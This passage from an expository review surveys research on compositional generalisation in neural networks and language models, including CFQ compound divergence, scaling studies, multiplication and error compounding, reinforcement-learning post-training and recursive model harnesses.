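Keysers and colleagues call the basic elements of an example atoms and the ways of combining them compounds. In questions about films, the atoms include the verbs "directed" and "produced", the names, and patterns such as "Who [verb] [film]?". "Who directed [film]?" is a compound. Suppose a network trains on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", and is tested on "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?". Each atom is equally common in both sets, but the pairings of verb and pattern are new. A good split makes the two sets as similar as possible in their atoms, so that unfamiliar words can't explain a failure, and as different as possible in their compounds.

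To compare two distributions, Keysers and colleagues use the Chernoff coefficient:

C_α(P‖Q) = Σ p_k^α × q_k^(1−α)

Here p_k is the share of item k in the training set and q_k is its share in the test set. The coefficient is 1 when the two distributions are identical and 0 when they have nothing in common, and the divergence is 1 minus the coefficient. For atoms, α is 0.5, which treats the two sets alike. For compounds it is 0.1, so

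compound divergence = 1 − Σ p_k^0.1 × q_k^0.9

Raising a training share to the power 0.1 pushes it towards 1 unless it is zero (0.1 becomes 0.79). The measure therefore depends much more on whether a compound occurs in training than on how often.

For example, a dataset might have two compounds, "who directed" and "who produced", which make up 90% and 10% of the training compounds, and 10% and 90% of the test compounds. The coefficient is then 0.9^0.1 × 0.1^0.9 + 0.1^0.1 × 0.9^0.9, or 0.125 + 0.722 = 0.847. The divergence is only 0.15, even though the proportions are reversed. If the training set has no "who produced", the second term becomes zero, the coefficient falls to 0.126 and the divergence rises to 0.87. With an exponent of 0.5, the same change would raise the divergence only from 0.40 to 0.68.

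### CFQ

Keysers and colleagues applied the method to a dataset they built for it, Compositional Freebase Questions (CFQ). It has 239,357 English questions, many of them about films, and the network must translate each one into a query in the database language SPARQL. A program generated the questions from 443 rules and recorded which rules it used for each. The atoms are these rules, and the compounds are groups of linked rule applications. A compound that nearly always occurs inside a larger one gets little weight, so that the same novelty doesn't count twice.

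An algorithm then adds questions one at a time to the training set or the test set, picking each so that both divergences stay close to their targets. In the hardest splits, the compound divergence is about 0.7 and the atom divergence is 0.02. Earlier ways of splitting give much lower compound divergences on CFQ, below 0.01 for holding out whole question or query patterns and 0.18 for holding out the longest queries.

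The table shows average accuracy on random splits and on the splits with maximum compound divergence. The Universal Transformer applies the same weights in every layer.

| Network | CFQ, random | CFQ, maximum divergence | SCAN, random | SCAN, maximum divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 97.4% | 14.9% | 99.9% | 6.1% |
| Transformer | 98.5% | 17.9% | 100.0% | 1.1% |
| Universal Transformer | 98.0% | 18.9% | 99.9% | 1.2% |

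The CFQ networks were trained on about 96,000 questions, so they had plenty of data by ordinary standards. Their most common error was leaving out part of the query. Given "Which female Spanish film producer was M3's spouse?", where M3 stands for a name, the best system ignored "female".

Keysers and colleagues also built splits with intermediate levels of compound divergence, and accuracy fell steadily as divergence rose. Compound divergence accounted for 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy, depending on the network (an R² of 0.81 to 0.88), whereas the ratio of training length to test length accounted for only 11% to 22%. Networks were already known to do badly on longer inputs, so this was useful evidence that new combinations cause errors separately from length.

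Divergence predicts average accuracy better than accuracy on individual splits. The three maximum-divergence splits of CFQ have almost the same divergence, between 0.69 and 0.71, yet the networks scored between 29% and 37% on one of them and must have averaged only about 10% on the other two. Something that divergence does not measure made those two much harder.

### Human questions, more data and a language model

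Human-written questions don't come with a record of the rules behind them, so Shaw, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation*, defined atoms and compounds from the formal query alone. This let them build high-divergence splits of GeoQuery, a set of human-written questions about US geography. In their tests, T5, a transformer pretrained on a large body of text, scored 54.3% on the high-divergence split (divergence 0.19) but only 39.1% on a split by length, which had slightly lower divergence (0.17).

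About 4% of the questions in the length split contained an atom missing from training, which can explain only about four points of that 15-point difference. T5's outputs on the length splits were not significantly longer than the longest ones in training. Length thus adds a difficulty that compound divergence doesn't measure. Keysers and colleagues had seen a hint of this when their own split by query length produced lower accuracy than its divergence predicted. The weak correlation with length in CFQ therefore doesn't show that length is harmless.

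Results on generated languages also transferred poorly to questions written by people. CGPS, a network designed with SCAN in mind, scored 20.3% on SCAN's length split, compared with 14.4% for T5, but on GeoQuery's length split it scored 9.3%, compared with 39.1% for T5.

In *-CFQ*, Tsarkov, Tihon and colleagues (2020) tested whether more training data could close the gap. They generated up to 41 times as many questions as CFQ has and trained transformers on as many as 900,000 of them. Even then, a modest compound divergence of 0.2 produced about ten times as many errors as a random split. But accuracy on the high-divergence splits was still improving at that point, while on random splits it had levelled off. They kept the network size and the number of training steps fixed, so a bigger network might have benefited more from the extra questions.

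*Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) did raise the CFQ score, by giving a large language model worked examples of how to break a sentence into phrases. For each test question, a program picked 4 to 35 solved questions that together covered its phrases, from a pool of 1,000 (about 1% of the training data). The model then translated a series of simpler questions before the full one. This method averaged 95% on the maximum-divergence splits, while the best earlier specialised system had scored under 91%. This shows that transformers can handle CFQ's new combinations, but not that they can discover the structure unaided, because people demonstrated the decomposition and the model's pretraining text was unknown.

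### What the training data must cover

Compound divergence measures how new the combinations are. It leaves open whether the training data contain enough information to get them right. Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, proved a condition under which they do, for data with the form

f(z) = C(φ₁(z₁), …, φ_K(z_K))

Each z_k describes one component, φ_k turns the description into the component, and C puts the components together. The main example is a picture of two sprites (simple shapes) on a black background. The descriptions z₁ and z₂ give each sprite's position, shape, size and colour. The functions φ₁ and φ₂ draw the sprites separately, and C lays one drawing over the other.

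The training data must first have what Wiedemer and colleagues call compositional support: every version of each component that occurs in the test must also occur in training, although not with every version of the others. Suppose that training shows sprite a with b, a′ with b, and a with b′. If C simply adds the two drawings together, the missing picture follows by arithmetic:

f(a′, b′) = f(a′, b) + f(a, b′) − f(a, b)

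This no longer works when one sprite can hide the other. The data then also need sufficient support, which means that for every version of the back sprite, the training pictures must put the front sprite in enough different places that each pixel of the back sprite is visible at least once. If both conditions and some technical smoothness assumptions hold, any model that uses the correct C and fits the training data perfectly will also be right on every new combination.

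The requirement that the model use the correct C is crucial. Wiedemer and colleagues trained two networks to draw the pictures from the descriptions, using the same training pictures, in which one sprite varied while the other stayed almost fixed. One network had the overlaying step built in, and the other was an ordinary network of matching size. Both did well on pictures like those in training, with an R² of 0.957 for the structured network and 0.948 for the ordinary one. Over all combinations, the structured network still scored 0.951, but the ordinary one fell to −0.500, which is worse than giving the average picture every time.

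Breaking the conditions harmed the structured network too. When training left out a range of positions for one sprite, R² fell to 0.895, and the errors were concentrated in that range. When the sprites were always so close together that parts of the back one were never visible, R² fell to 0.589. But the conditions are sufficient rather than necessary, since a version with transparent sprites violates the second condition and still scored 0.979. The theorem also has limited reach outside such settings, because in language nobody can give the network the correct C in advance, and real networks rarely fit their training data perfectly.

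### New combinations in images

In *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness*, Mason, Sasaki and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test with corrupted images. They trained networks on clean images and on images with one of six corruptions: changed contrast, blur, noise, inverted colours, a quarter turn or a swirl. They then tested the networks on 160 sequences of two to six corruptions. As with the sprites, the training images showed each component separately, in this case as the only corruption in an otherwise clean image.

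On handwritten characters, everyday objects and faces, ordinary networks were nearly as accurate with one corruption as with clean images. They remained far above chance with two corruptions and did fairly well with three, but rarely beat chance with five or six. Some of this decline is unavoidable because blur and noise destroy detail. But the networks were less accurate than on clean images for every pair of corruptions, including colour inversion with rotation, which destroys no detail.

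Mason and colleagues then tried two remedies. Training a network to represent an image in the same way under each corruption on its own, a standard approach to robustness, helped only slightly. Training a separate module to undo each corruption helped more, and this modular network had the best average in nearly every comparison. However, the experimenters told it which corruptions were present, information that a deployed system would lack. Its results also varied a lot with the random seed, and the main comparison uses one seed, which Mason and colleagues chose from three because they found it the most instructive. The evidence for this ranking of methods is therefore weaker than the evidence that ordinary networks fail.

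### Whether scale is enough

Both sets of experiments gave ordinary networks a narrow selection of combinations. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) varied the selection. The networks had to identify two attributes of each image, such as colour and shape, each with n possible values. During training, each value appeared in only k combinations. With n = 3 and k = 2, for example, the training images might include red squares and red circles but no red triangles.

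With n = 3 and k = 2, a ResNet-50 (a standard image network) trained from scratch was almost perfect on familiar combinations, but its accuracy at recognising coloured digits fell by about 78% when digit and colour formed a new pair. In every dataset, accuracy on at least one attribute fell by only 3% to 17%.

Uselis and colleagues then gave the network up to four times as many images of the same combinations. Accuracy on new combinations was still 60–80% lower than on familiar ones. This is limited evidence against larger datasets, because the test used k = 1, meaning that each colour occurred with exactly one shape. The network could therefore predict both labels from colour alone during training, and more images of the same combinations wouldn't correct this.

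Training on more of the possible combinations improved accuracy on the rest. With less than about 10% of them in training, accuracy was no better than guessing. With 25% to 75%, it reached 60–80%, and with more than 75%, it passed 90% on most of the datasets. These figures are somewhat inflated because Uselis and colleagues used the test set to choose which version of each network to keep.

The networks with the widest training also learned to represent an image roughly as the sum of one vector for each attribute. Uselis and colleagues proved that if this structure were exact and the vectors sufficiently independent, two combinations per value would be enough to classify all the others, for much the same reason as in the sprite arithmetic. But the networks developed the structure only after training on most of the combinations, when few were left to generalise to. Pretrained image models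 such as CLIP and DINOv2 partly had this structure, and scored above 90% on some attributes and much lower on others.

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. Each of their tasks combined up to K of M available modules. In the main experiments, each module was a matrix of weights, and a weighted sum of the chosen matrices defined a small network. The network under test was a multilayer perceptron, a basic kind of neural network with no special structure for combining modules. It received an input and a description of the task, and had to produce the small network's output.

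Redhardt and colleagues found that networks did better on held-out tasks when they were trained on a larger number of different tasks, and that larger networks did better when there were enough training tasks. The number of training tasks needed for an R² above 0.95 grew more slowly than the total number of possible tasks. When there were 16 modules and each task used up to three, networks scored between 0.95 and 1.00 on held-out tasks for all six ways of describing a task, such as naming the modules in a sentence or giving a few examples of the task's inputs and outputs.

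The two papers seem to contradict each other mainly because they use "scaling data" to mean different things. Uselis and colleagues added more images of the same combinations, while Redhardt and colleagues added more combinations. Uselis and colleagues also found that adding combinations helped, but they call this diversity. Redhardt and colleagues found that coverage mattered as well. Performance fell if a module was missing from training, if some modules occurred only with one another, or if a few modules were rare. Having a few very common modules did no harm.

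The image networks needed most of the combinations in training, while Redhardt and colleagues held out up to 99.9% of the tasks in some experiments. Comparing these percentages is misleading because the total number of combinations can differ greatly. One per cent of a million tasks is 10,000 combinations, while 75% of a ten-by-ten grid of colours and shapes is 75. The perceptron also received a description that specified the modules unambiguously, whereas the image network had to learn from pixels which features belonged to which attribute.

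Redhardt and colleagues also proved that a perceptron can solve their main family of tasks with a number of neurons that grows in proportion to the number of modules, although memorising every task would take exponentially more. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find such a compact solution. For ordinary images and text, nobody knows the full list of modules, so nobody can check whether a dataset covers them.

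### When different sequences are the same function

All these measurements assume that a combination is new if it didn't occur in training. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) challenged that assumption in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, using tasks in which a network applies a sequence of functions to a string of letters. Suppose one function sorts the letters and another, "mode", returns the most frequent letter. Sorting doesn't change which letter is most frequent, and sorting a single letter does nothing, so "sort, then mode" and "mode, then sort" always give the same answer. A network trained on one order can get the other right without combining anything.

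Pruthi and colleagues call two sequences composition equivalent if they give the same output for every input in the set under study. An equivalence class is a group of such sequences. Their measure of overlap between training and test is

δ = (test sequences that share a class with some training sequence) ÷ (all test sequences)

δ ranges from 0, where every test sequence does something that no training sequence does, to 1, where every test sequence has an equivalent in training.

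Pruthi and colleagues built two datasets, each with six functions. In the uniform dataset, every function replaces each letter with another according to a random table, so applying the functions in a different order almost certainly gives a different result. They checked this on 1,000 random strings and found no two sequences of functions that matched. The diverse dataset uses operations such as sorting, joining strings, keeping only the vowels and finding the most frequent letter, so many sequences are exactly or partially equivalent.

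The experiment used two kinds of small transformer. Direct models learned to give only the final answer, while step-by-step models learned to write the result of every function in turn. A random 20% of the function sequences formed the test. Both kinds of model got all the training examples right and scored 90–100% on new strings with function sequences seen in training.

On the uniform dataset, direct models scored zero on new sequences of every length from two to six functions. Step-by-step models were nearly perfect when the test and training sequences had the same number of functions. Transformers with 12 layers instead of three showed the same pattern.

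Pruthi and colleagues then padded the sequences with a function that does nothing. The direct models' scores on the same dataset rose from zero to nearly perfect. The other functions produce the same result wherever the padding goes, so most test sequences now had an equivalent in the training data. A model with no compositional generalisation could therefore score very well on a benchmark that pads its sequences for convenience.

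In the diverse dataset, many sequences agree on some inputs and not others, so the experimenters had to decide how much agreement was enough to group them. They compared the sequences' outputs on 1,000 random strings, linked any two sequences that agreed on more than a threshold share of the strings, and treated each linked group as a class. The table gives the direct models' accuracy for different thresholds.

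| Agreement needed to link two sequences | Accuracy with no shared classes | Accuracy with all classes shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 70% |
| 25% | 8% | 73% |
| 50% | 28% | 84% |
| 75% | 68% | 88% |
| 95% | 84% | 91% |

When two sequences must agree on at least 95% of strings to count as equivalent, sharing classes between training and test sets seems to make little difference. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this to partial equivalences. Two sequences that agree on 90% of strings count as different, so a split with supposedly no overlap still contains many near-copies. They prefer the 1% threshold, which removes even weak matches.

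At 1%, the 720 orderings of the six functions fall into just 14 classes, and two members of a class may agree on only one string in a hundred. In the two classes that Pruthi and colleagues display, the sequences mostly end with the same few functions. Assigning different classes to training and test therefore probably also changes which functions appear last in each, and this could lower accuracy by itself. The table can't separate the two effects. The zero on the uniform dataset is clearer evidence, because the experimenters split those sequences at random, without defining classes.

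### Module coverage

Changes in where functions appear are the second factor that Pruthi and colleagues measured. They use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a test distribution q and a training distribution p is Σ q log(q/p). It is zero when the distributions match and grows without limit as something common in the test becomes rarer in training. The position-wise measure compares how often each function appears in a given position and averages over the k positions:

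D_pos = (1/k) Σ_i KL(test distribution at position i ‖ training distribution at position i)

The pair-wise measure does the same for neighbouring pairs of functions, taking all positions together. If two functions are equally common in first position in the test, but one of them fills that position in 90% of the training sequences, the KL divergence for that position is 0.51. KL divergence measures coverage more finely than Wiedemer's compositional support, which depends only on whether a component occurs in training.

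Accuracy fell steadily as the position-wise divergence grew, for both step-by-step and direct models. This helps explain why step-by-step models did well only near their training length. Changing the number of functions changed the amount of padding and put functions in unfamiliar positions. On the uniform dataset, step-by-step models that numbered positions from the start were more sensitive to this divergence than those that represented the distance between tokens. Csordás and colleagues had found something similar on SCAN. New pairs of neighbours reduced accuracy only slightly on the uniform dataset, except in extreme cases.

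Step-by-step models did not always use the steps they wrote, so reading those steps as an explanation of the answer could be misleading. On the diverse dataset, the models often wrote wrong intermediate results followed by the right final answer, apparently because equivalences gave them a shortcut to the answer. They did this much less on the uniform dataset, where the steps and answers were equally accurate.

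Models that don't write out intermediate steps may still be able to produce new functions. Redhardt and colleagues' perceptrons did so on task families defined so that no two task descriptions give the same function. However, those tasks added modules together instead of applying them one after another, and offered far more than 720 combinations. Redhardt and colleagues also measured success with R², which gives credit for close answers, whereas Pruthi and colleagues counted an output as correct only if every letter matched. Pruthi and colleagues' score of zero was for small transformers on sequences of letter substitutions, and how far it extends is an open question.

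Pruthi and colleagues looked for the same effect in Llama 3 8B, a pretrained language model, using LiveCodeBench, a benchmark that includes predicting the output of short programs. The benchmark has several programs for the same problem, and they treated each such group as an equivalence class. Fine-tuning on some of a problem's programs substantially raised accuracy on its other programs, while fine-tuning only on programs for other problems barely helped. The pattern remained when they replaced the function names with random strings, so the model was not simply matching names to answers.

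However, programs for the same problem can share more than their overall function, and Pruthi and colleagues could not control the programs' length, structure or components. A few problems also improved without any equivalent program in the fine-tuning data. Pruthi and colleagues therefore do not claim that equivalence was the only cause of the improvement. They also leave open how their two measures would apply to nested or branching combinations.

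## Tests on large language models

A held-out test works only if the held-out combinations are new to the network. Lake and Baroni knew they were, because their networks started with random weights and were trained only on SCAN. With a large language model, outsiders rarely know what was in the training text. A combination that the experimenter kept out of the examples may have occurred in pretraining, so a correct answer could come from memory. Xu, Wang and Wang (2026) call this combination leakage in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*. Leakage mostly inflates scores, so a low score is still informative, but a high one needs separate evidence that the combination was new.

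Inventing words is one way around this problem. *Evaluating Morphological Compositional Generalization in Large Language Models* (Ismayilzada, Circi and colleagues, 2024) used Turkish and Finnish, which build long words by adding endings to a root. The model received a root and a list of endings, not always in the right order, and had to assemble the word. In another version, an invented root replaced the real one, and the prompt gave the real root as its definition. GPT-4 scored 43 percentage points below native speakers with real Turkish roots and 51 points below with invented ones. Switching to invented roots lowered GPT-4's score by about 10 points and the native speakers' score by about 3. The human scores come from only two people per language. An invented root makes the whole word new, but the model may have seen the same sequence of endings on other roots, so the method removes only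 part of the leakage.

Arithmetic can also test whether a model generalises, because there are 81 million ways to pair two four-digit numbers and a model is unlikely to have seen most of the products.

### Multiplication in *Faith and Fate*

The best-known study of this kind, *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023), is now mainly of historical interest. It found that GPT-4 got only 59% of multiplications of two three-digit numbers right, and ChatGPT 55%. The study described each problem as a computation graph, in which every node is an intermediate result and the arrows show which earlier results it depends on. To work out 7 × 49, for example, one computes 7 × 9 = 63, writes 3 and carries 6, computes 7 × 4 = 28, and adds the 6 to get 34, which gives 343. Larger numbers need wider and deeper graphs.

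To rule out lack of practice as the cause, Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications up to a certain size. It became nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on, but its accuracy fell sharply on larger ones. Training it to write out every step gave the same pattern. Csordás and colleagues had raised the transformer's score on COGS by training for longer, but longer training didn't help here, even in runs that cost $50,000 without written steps and $40,000 with them.

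Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models were matching pieces of computation they had seen before instead of applying a general procedure. When a model got a test problem right, the partial computations it needed had occurred more often in the training data than when it got one wrong. The models also learned shortcuts for some digits, such as that the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers. On multiplications of four-digit by two-digit numbers, a size missing from training, 82.3% of the correct final answers followed written working that contained at least one error, so the written steps can't have been a full account of how the model reached those answers.

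The evidence about partial computations is only a correlation, and common computations may also be the easier ones. Dziri and colleagues had no access to the models' internal values and could not check. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) did look inside trained networks, and its explanation puts more of the blame on the training method. Number the digits of the two factors from the right, starting at zero, and call them a and b. Digit k of the product is then

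c_k = (s_k + r_(k−1)) mod 10, where s_k = Σ a_i × b_j over all pairs with i + j = k

and r_(k−1) is the carry from the digit before. For 23 × 45, s₀ is 3 × 5 = 15, so the last digit is 5 and the carry is 1. Next, s₁ is 3 × 4 + 2 × 5 = 22, which makes 23 with the carry, so the next digit is 3 and the carry is 2. A digit in the middle of a long product depends on many pairs of digits in different places, both directly and through the carries. A network with standard fine-tuning did not bring all this information together. A network trained by implicit chain of thought, a method that begins with written steps and gradually removes them, did. Transformers can therefore learn multiplication, but ordinary training on questions and answers may not get them there.

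### How errors compound

Dziri and colleagues also argued on theoretical grounds that any model that makes occasional mistakes will fail on long problems. If each step independently succeeds with probability p, then n steps all succeed with probability pⁿ. At 95% accuracy per step, the chance of completing 20 steps without an error is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The last column of the table gives the number of steps at which the chance of a perfect run falls below one half, which is ln(0.5) ÷ ln(p), rounded up.

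| Accuracy per step | 20 steps all right | 100 steps all right | Steps until success falls below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 693 |

The same formula can also be read optimistically. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% lets a model complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate, though the gain looks negligible on a test of single steps.

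The argument also depends on mistakes being permanent. Dziri and colleagues allow for some recovery in a second theorem, about a procedure that applies the same operation again and again. Let ε be the chance of an error at each step and c the greatest chance of getting back to the right value after one. If s_n is the probability of being right after n steps, then

s_n ≤ (1 − ε) × s_(n−1) + c × (1 − s_(n−1))

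and in the long run accuracy can't exceed c ÷ (c + ε). With ε = 0.05 and c = 0.01, the ceiling is 17%. They assume that c is tiny, because a model that carries on from a wrong number will return to the right one only by luck. But if a model checks its work and catches errors, c may be large. At c = 0.45 the ceiling is 90%, with the same error rate. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect failure from a model that corrects itself well.

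### What reasoning models changed

Reasoning models are language models that learn, usually through reinforcement learning, to write out their working at length before they answer. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested how far this helps when the model is told exactly what to do, using a task that requires no planning and almost no knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

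Without written reasoning, all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, yet even the best open model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. The error rate rose as the task went on, contrary to the simple formula's assumption that it is constant. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of mistakes. The more mistakes the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Very large models were almost perfectly accurate after a long, correct history but did worse when it contained errors. Reasoning versions of the Qwen3 models stayed accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong.

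Sinha and colleagues then measured how many numbers a model could look up and add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Models answering directly, including the very large DeepSeek-V3, handled at most six. With written reasoning, GPT-5 handled 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the steps were independent and mistakes were never corrected, 80% success over 2,176 steps would mean about one error in 10,000 steps.

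This undermines the prediction that compounding errors would limit language models to short chains of steps. It is less informative about how models handle new combinations, because the test repeats one simple operation, and a running sum doesn't have to be computed in order. Sinha and colleagues consider success on the test necessary but not sufficient for long real tasks.

Most of the gain depends on models being able to write out their reasoning. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff find that the length of task models can complete without written reasoning has doubled roughly every year. The ability of the network alone is therefore growing too, but more slowly than that of models that can write as they work, for which the evaluation organisation METR found a doubling every few months.

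### Compositionality as compression

All these tests measure compositionality indirectly, through right and wrong answers. Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*, tried to define it directly. They object that the usual principle of compositionality excludes almost nothing. "He kicked the bucket" satisfies it because some function assigns a meaning to that string of words, but nobody would call the idiom compositional. The principle also treats compositionality as all or nothing, whereas English is mostly compositional with many exceptions. Finally, it requires a sentence with known parts, and the parts of a pattern of activity in a network are not known.

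Their definition uses Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity K(Z) of an object Z is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and K(Z | W) is the length of the shortest program that produces it when given W. The compositionality of a representation is

C(Z) = K(Z) ÷ K(Z | W)

Here Z is a set of meanings, such as the vectors inside a network for many different inputs. W is a set of "sentences", strings of symbols that describe those vectors. The sentences need not belong to any human language, because W is whatever description makes the whole program shortest. The ratio is high when the meanings are complex (K(Z) is large) but a short program can rebuild them from the sentences.

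Evans's toy language has ten names and ten predicates, which form 100 sentences. A program that maps these sentences to their meanings needs only 20 entries and one rule if each meaning combines the meanings of the name and the predicate. It needs 100 entries if the meanings are unrelated, and the ratio then falls towards 1. A language whose sentences all meant the same thing would need an even shorter program, but it would not score well because there would be hardly anything to compress.

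This makes compositionality a matter of degree and excludes the arbitrary functions that the usual principle allows. However, no procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Researchers can only estimate it, and the estimate depends on how well they search for short programs.

### Asking a model to write the rule

Xu and colleagues turned the compression idea into a test for language models. They show the model every example in a dataset and ask it to write a program that generates the outputs. Because nothing is held out, the test doesn't rely on some combinations being new to the model, which reduces the effect of leakage.

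Each input is a string of four letters, and each output is a 4 × 4 grid of dots and stars. Every position in the string has two possible letters and controls four squares of the grid, so there are 16 strings in all. An ideal program needs eight short entries, one for each letter, giving the four squares it controls. If each letter and each square counts as one unit, an entry costs five units and the table costs 40. A program that simply lists the 16 complete examples costs 16 × (4 + 16) = 320 units. Each wrong output adds 20 units, the cost of listing that example separately. The score is

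C = 100 × (320 − L) ÷ 280

where L is the total cost, limited to the range from 40 to 320. For example, a program with a table of 80 units and two wrong outputs costs 120 and scores 71.

A letter could control a row, a column, a square block, or four randomly chosen squares. Each figure below is an average over 30 datasets.

| Model | Rows | Blocks | Columns | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 96 | 57 | 27 | 1 |
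| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93 | 43 | 30 | 10 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 85 | 48 | 15 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four arrangements are equally compositional, because comparing two strings that differ in one letter always reveals which squares that letter controls. But language models receive a grid as text, one row after another, so a row is an unbroken piece of text while a column is split up. Xu and colleagues suggest that the models relied on such visible regularities. In support of this, shuffling which letter controlled which row cut DeepSeek-R1's score from 90 to 27, even though each letter still controlled a whole row.

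When Xu and colleagues described the rule for a random layout in plain language, the four models they checked turned it into a correct program at least 98% of the time, so poor programming doesn't explain the low scores. A correct answer can still score low, because listing all 16 examples is correct but scores zero. Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to doing this on the random layouts. Its programs made almost no errors but were nearly as long as the full list.

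The models in the table date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores don't describe current systems. Xu and colleagues later ran the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2, which scored 65 on rows, 2 on blocks and zero on the others. They also gave it eight of the 16 examples and asked for the grids of unseen strings, as in an ordinary held-out test. It got 100% right for rows, 87% for blocks, 53% for columns and 30% for random layouts. A model can often apply a regularity that it doesn't write down. Even when it writes a good program, the experiment doesn't show that it uses those rules to produce its answers. Finding out would require evidence about its internal representations.

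### What reinforcement learning adds

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to copy correct answers token by token. In reinforcement learning, it produces several answers of its own, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Developers use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, so researchers have asked whether it teaches models to combine skills or just to use the skills they already have more reliably.

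The evidence from the older benchmarks favours the second view. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* compared the two methods on Llama 3.1 8B. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on SCAN's length split from 12% to 23%, and on the three hardest CFQ splits from an average of 81% to 84%. But when the experimenters drew ten answers for each SCAN command and counted it as solved if any answer was right, both methods scored about 24%. The model could already produce the correct answers after supervised training, and reinforcement learning made it more likely to give them first. Most commands that the model could not solve in ten tries remained unsolved after reinforcement learning.

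In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) tested language models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 4, 3, 2 and 2 can make 16 as 2 × 2 × 3 + 4. The researchers tested longer puzzles separately from new combinations, which many studies of reinforcement learning confuse. To test longer puzzles, they trained small Qwen2.5 models on puzzles with three and four numbers. Given 32 attempts, the models solved 68–75% of puzzles with five numbers and 41–45% with six.

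To test new combinations, Park and colleagues removed from training every puzzle built on the pattern A/B + C, including four-number extensions such as A/B + C + D. The model still learned to produce these patterns, first the short one and then the extensions. To check for leakage, the researchers also tested the model before reinforcement learning. It could already write expressions in the missing forms, but these very rarely solved the puzzles. Pretraining may therefore have supplied the patterns, and reinforcement learning may have taught the model when to use them, which is a gain in skill but a smaller one than inventing the patterns.

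Some combinations remained harder than others of the same length. On four-number puzzles whose main operation was division, the smallest model was right 88% of the time when it divided one pair of numbers by the other, but only 61% when it divided a single number by an expression containing the other three, as in A/(B − C/D). To write the second kind from left to right, the model must choose division before it has worked out the rest of the expression. The largest model had a smaller gap, 91% against 80%.

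In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on the parts of a task is enough, using operations on lists and other data structures. A single-step task might be to insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A composed task might then delete the item at position 0 and insert 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3]. They trained one copy of the model only on single-step tasks and another only on composed tasks, for the same number of training steps.

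Training on single steps improved accuracy on those steps but often did little for composed tasks. Training on composed tasks improved accuracy on them and generally maintained or improved it on single steps. The difference was greatest when a task split into branches whose results the model had to combine. On the longer branching tasks, the accuracy of the model trained on single steps fell almost to zero, although it hardly ever failed on the steps alone. He and colleagues attribute this partly to compounding errors and partly to coverage, since the middle of a long task produces states that single-step training never includes. The result resembles the failure seen on SCAN in 2018. But the main model in the study has only about four billion parameters, so the size of the effect may not carry over to frontier models.

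### Composition through code and sub-calls

Most language models now work inside a harness, a program that controls what text the model receives, runs the code it writes and returns the results. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, argue that a harness can do much of the generalising. An ordinary harness feeds all previous steps back into the model's input, which grows until it no longer resembles anything in training. Their preferred design, the Recursive Language Model (RLM), keeps the long input outside the network as a variable in a programming environment. The main model writes code that splits the input into pieces, sends each piece to a fresh call of a language model, and combines the answers. Each call therefore receives a short, familiar input, which they call "locally in-distribution", even though the whole task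 may be new.

To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained models with reinforcement learning on short versions of six tasks and evaluated them on versions 2 to 64 times as long. In the most extreme case, training inputs had 32,000 to 64,000 tokens and test inputs had two to four million. During training, the RLM's results on the long versions closely followed its results on the short ones. The same network without a harness often learned the short tasks faster, but improved much less on the long ones. For tasks that a program can solve, such as following links in a graph, a harness that only ran code also did well. Sub-calls were necessary for tasks where every piece needed a judgement about meaning, such as sorting thousands of questions by topic.

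Transfer was weaker where the new tasks didn't share the structure of the training tasks. On eight harder benchmarks, the same training raised the RLM's average from 15.3 to 22.3 with the weaker of two models, which only matched that model's average without a harness. With the stronger Qwen3.8-27B, it raised the average from 46.1 to 48.5. Synthetic training tasks designed around the benchmarks produced a larger gain, to 58.5. For each benchmark, a more capable model, Opus 5.5, used separate sample data to work out a suitable way to divide the problem, which the training then taught. Much of the decomposition therefore came from outside the model being tested, as in Drozdov and colleagues' work on CFQ.

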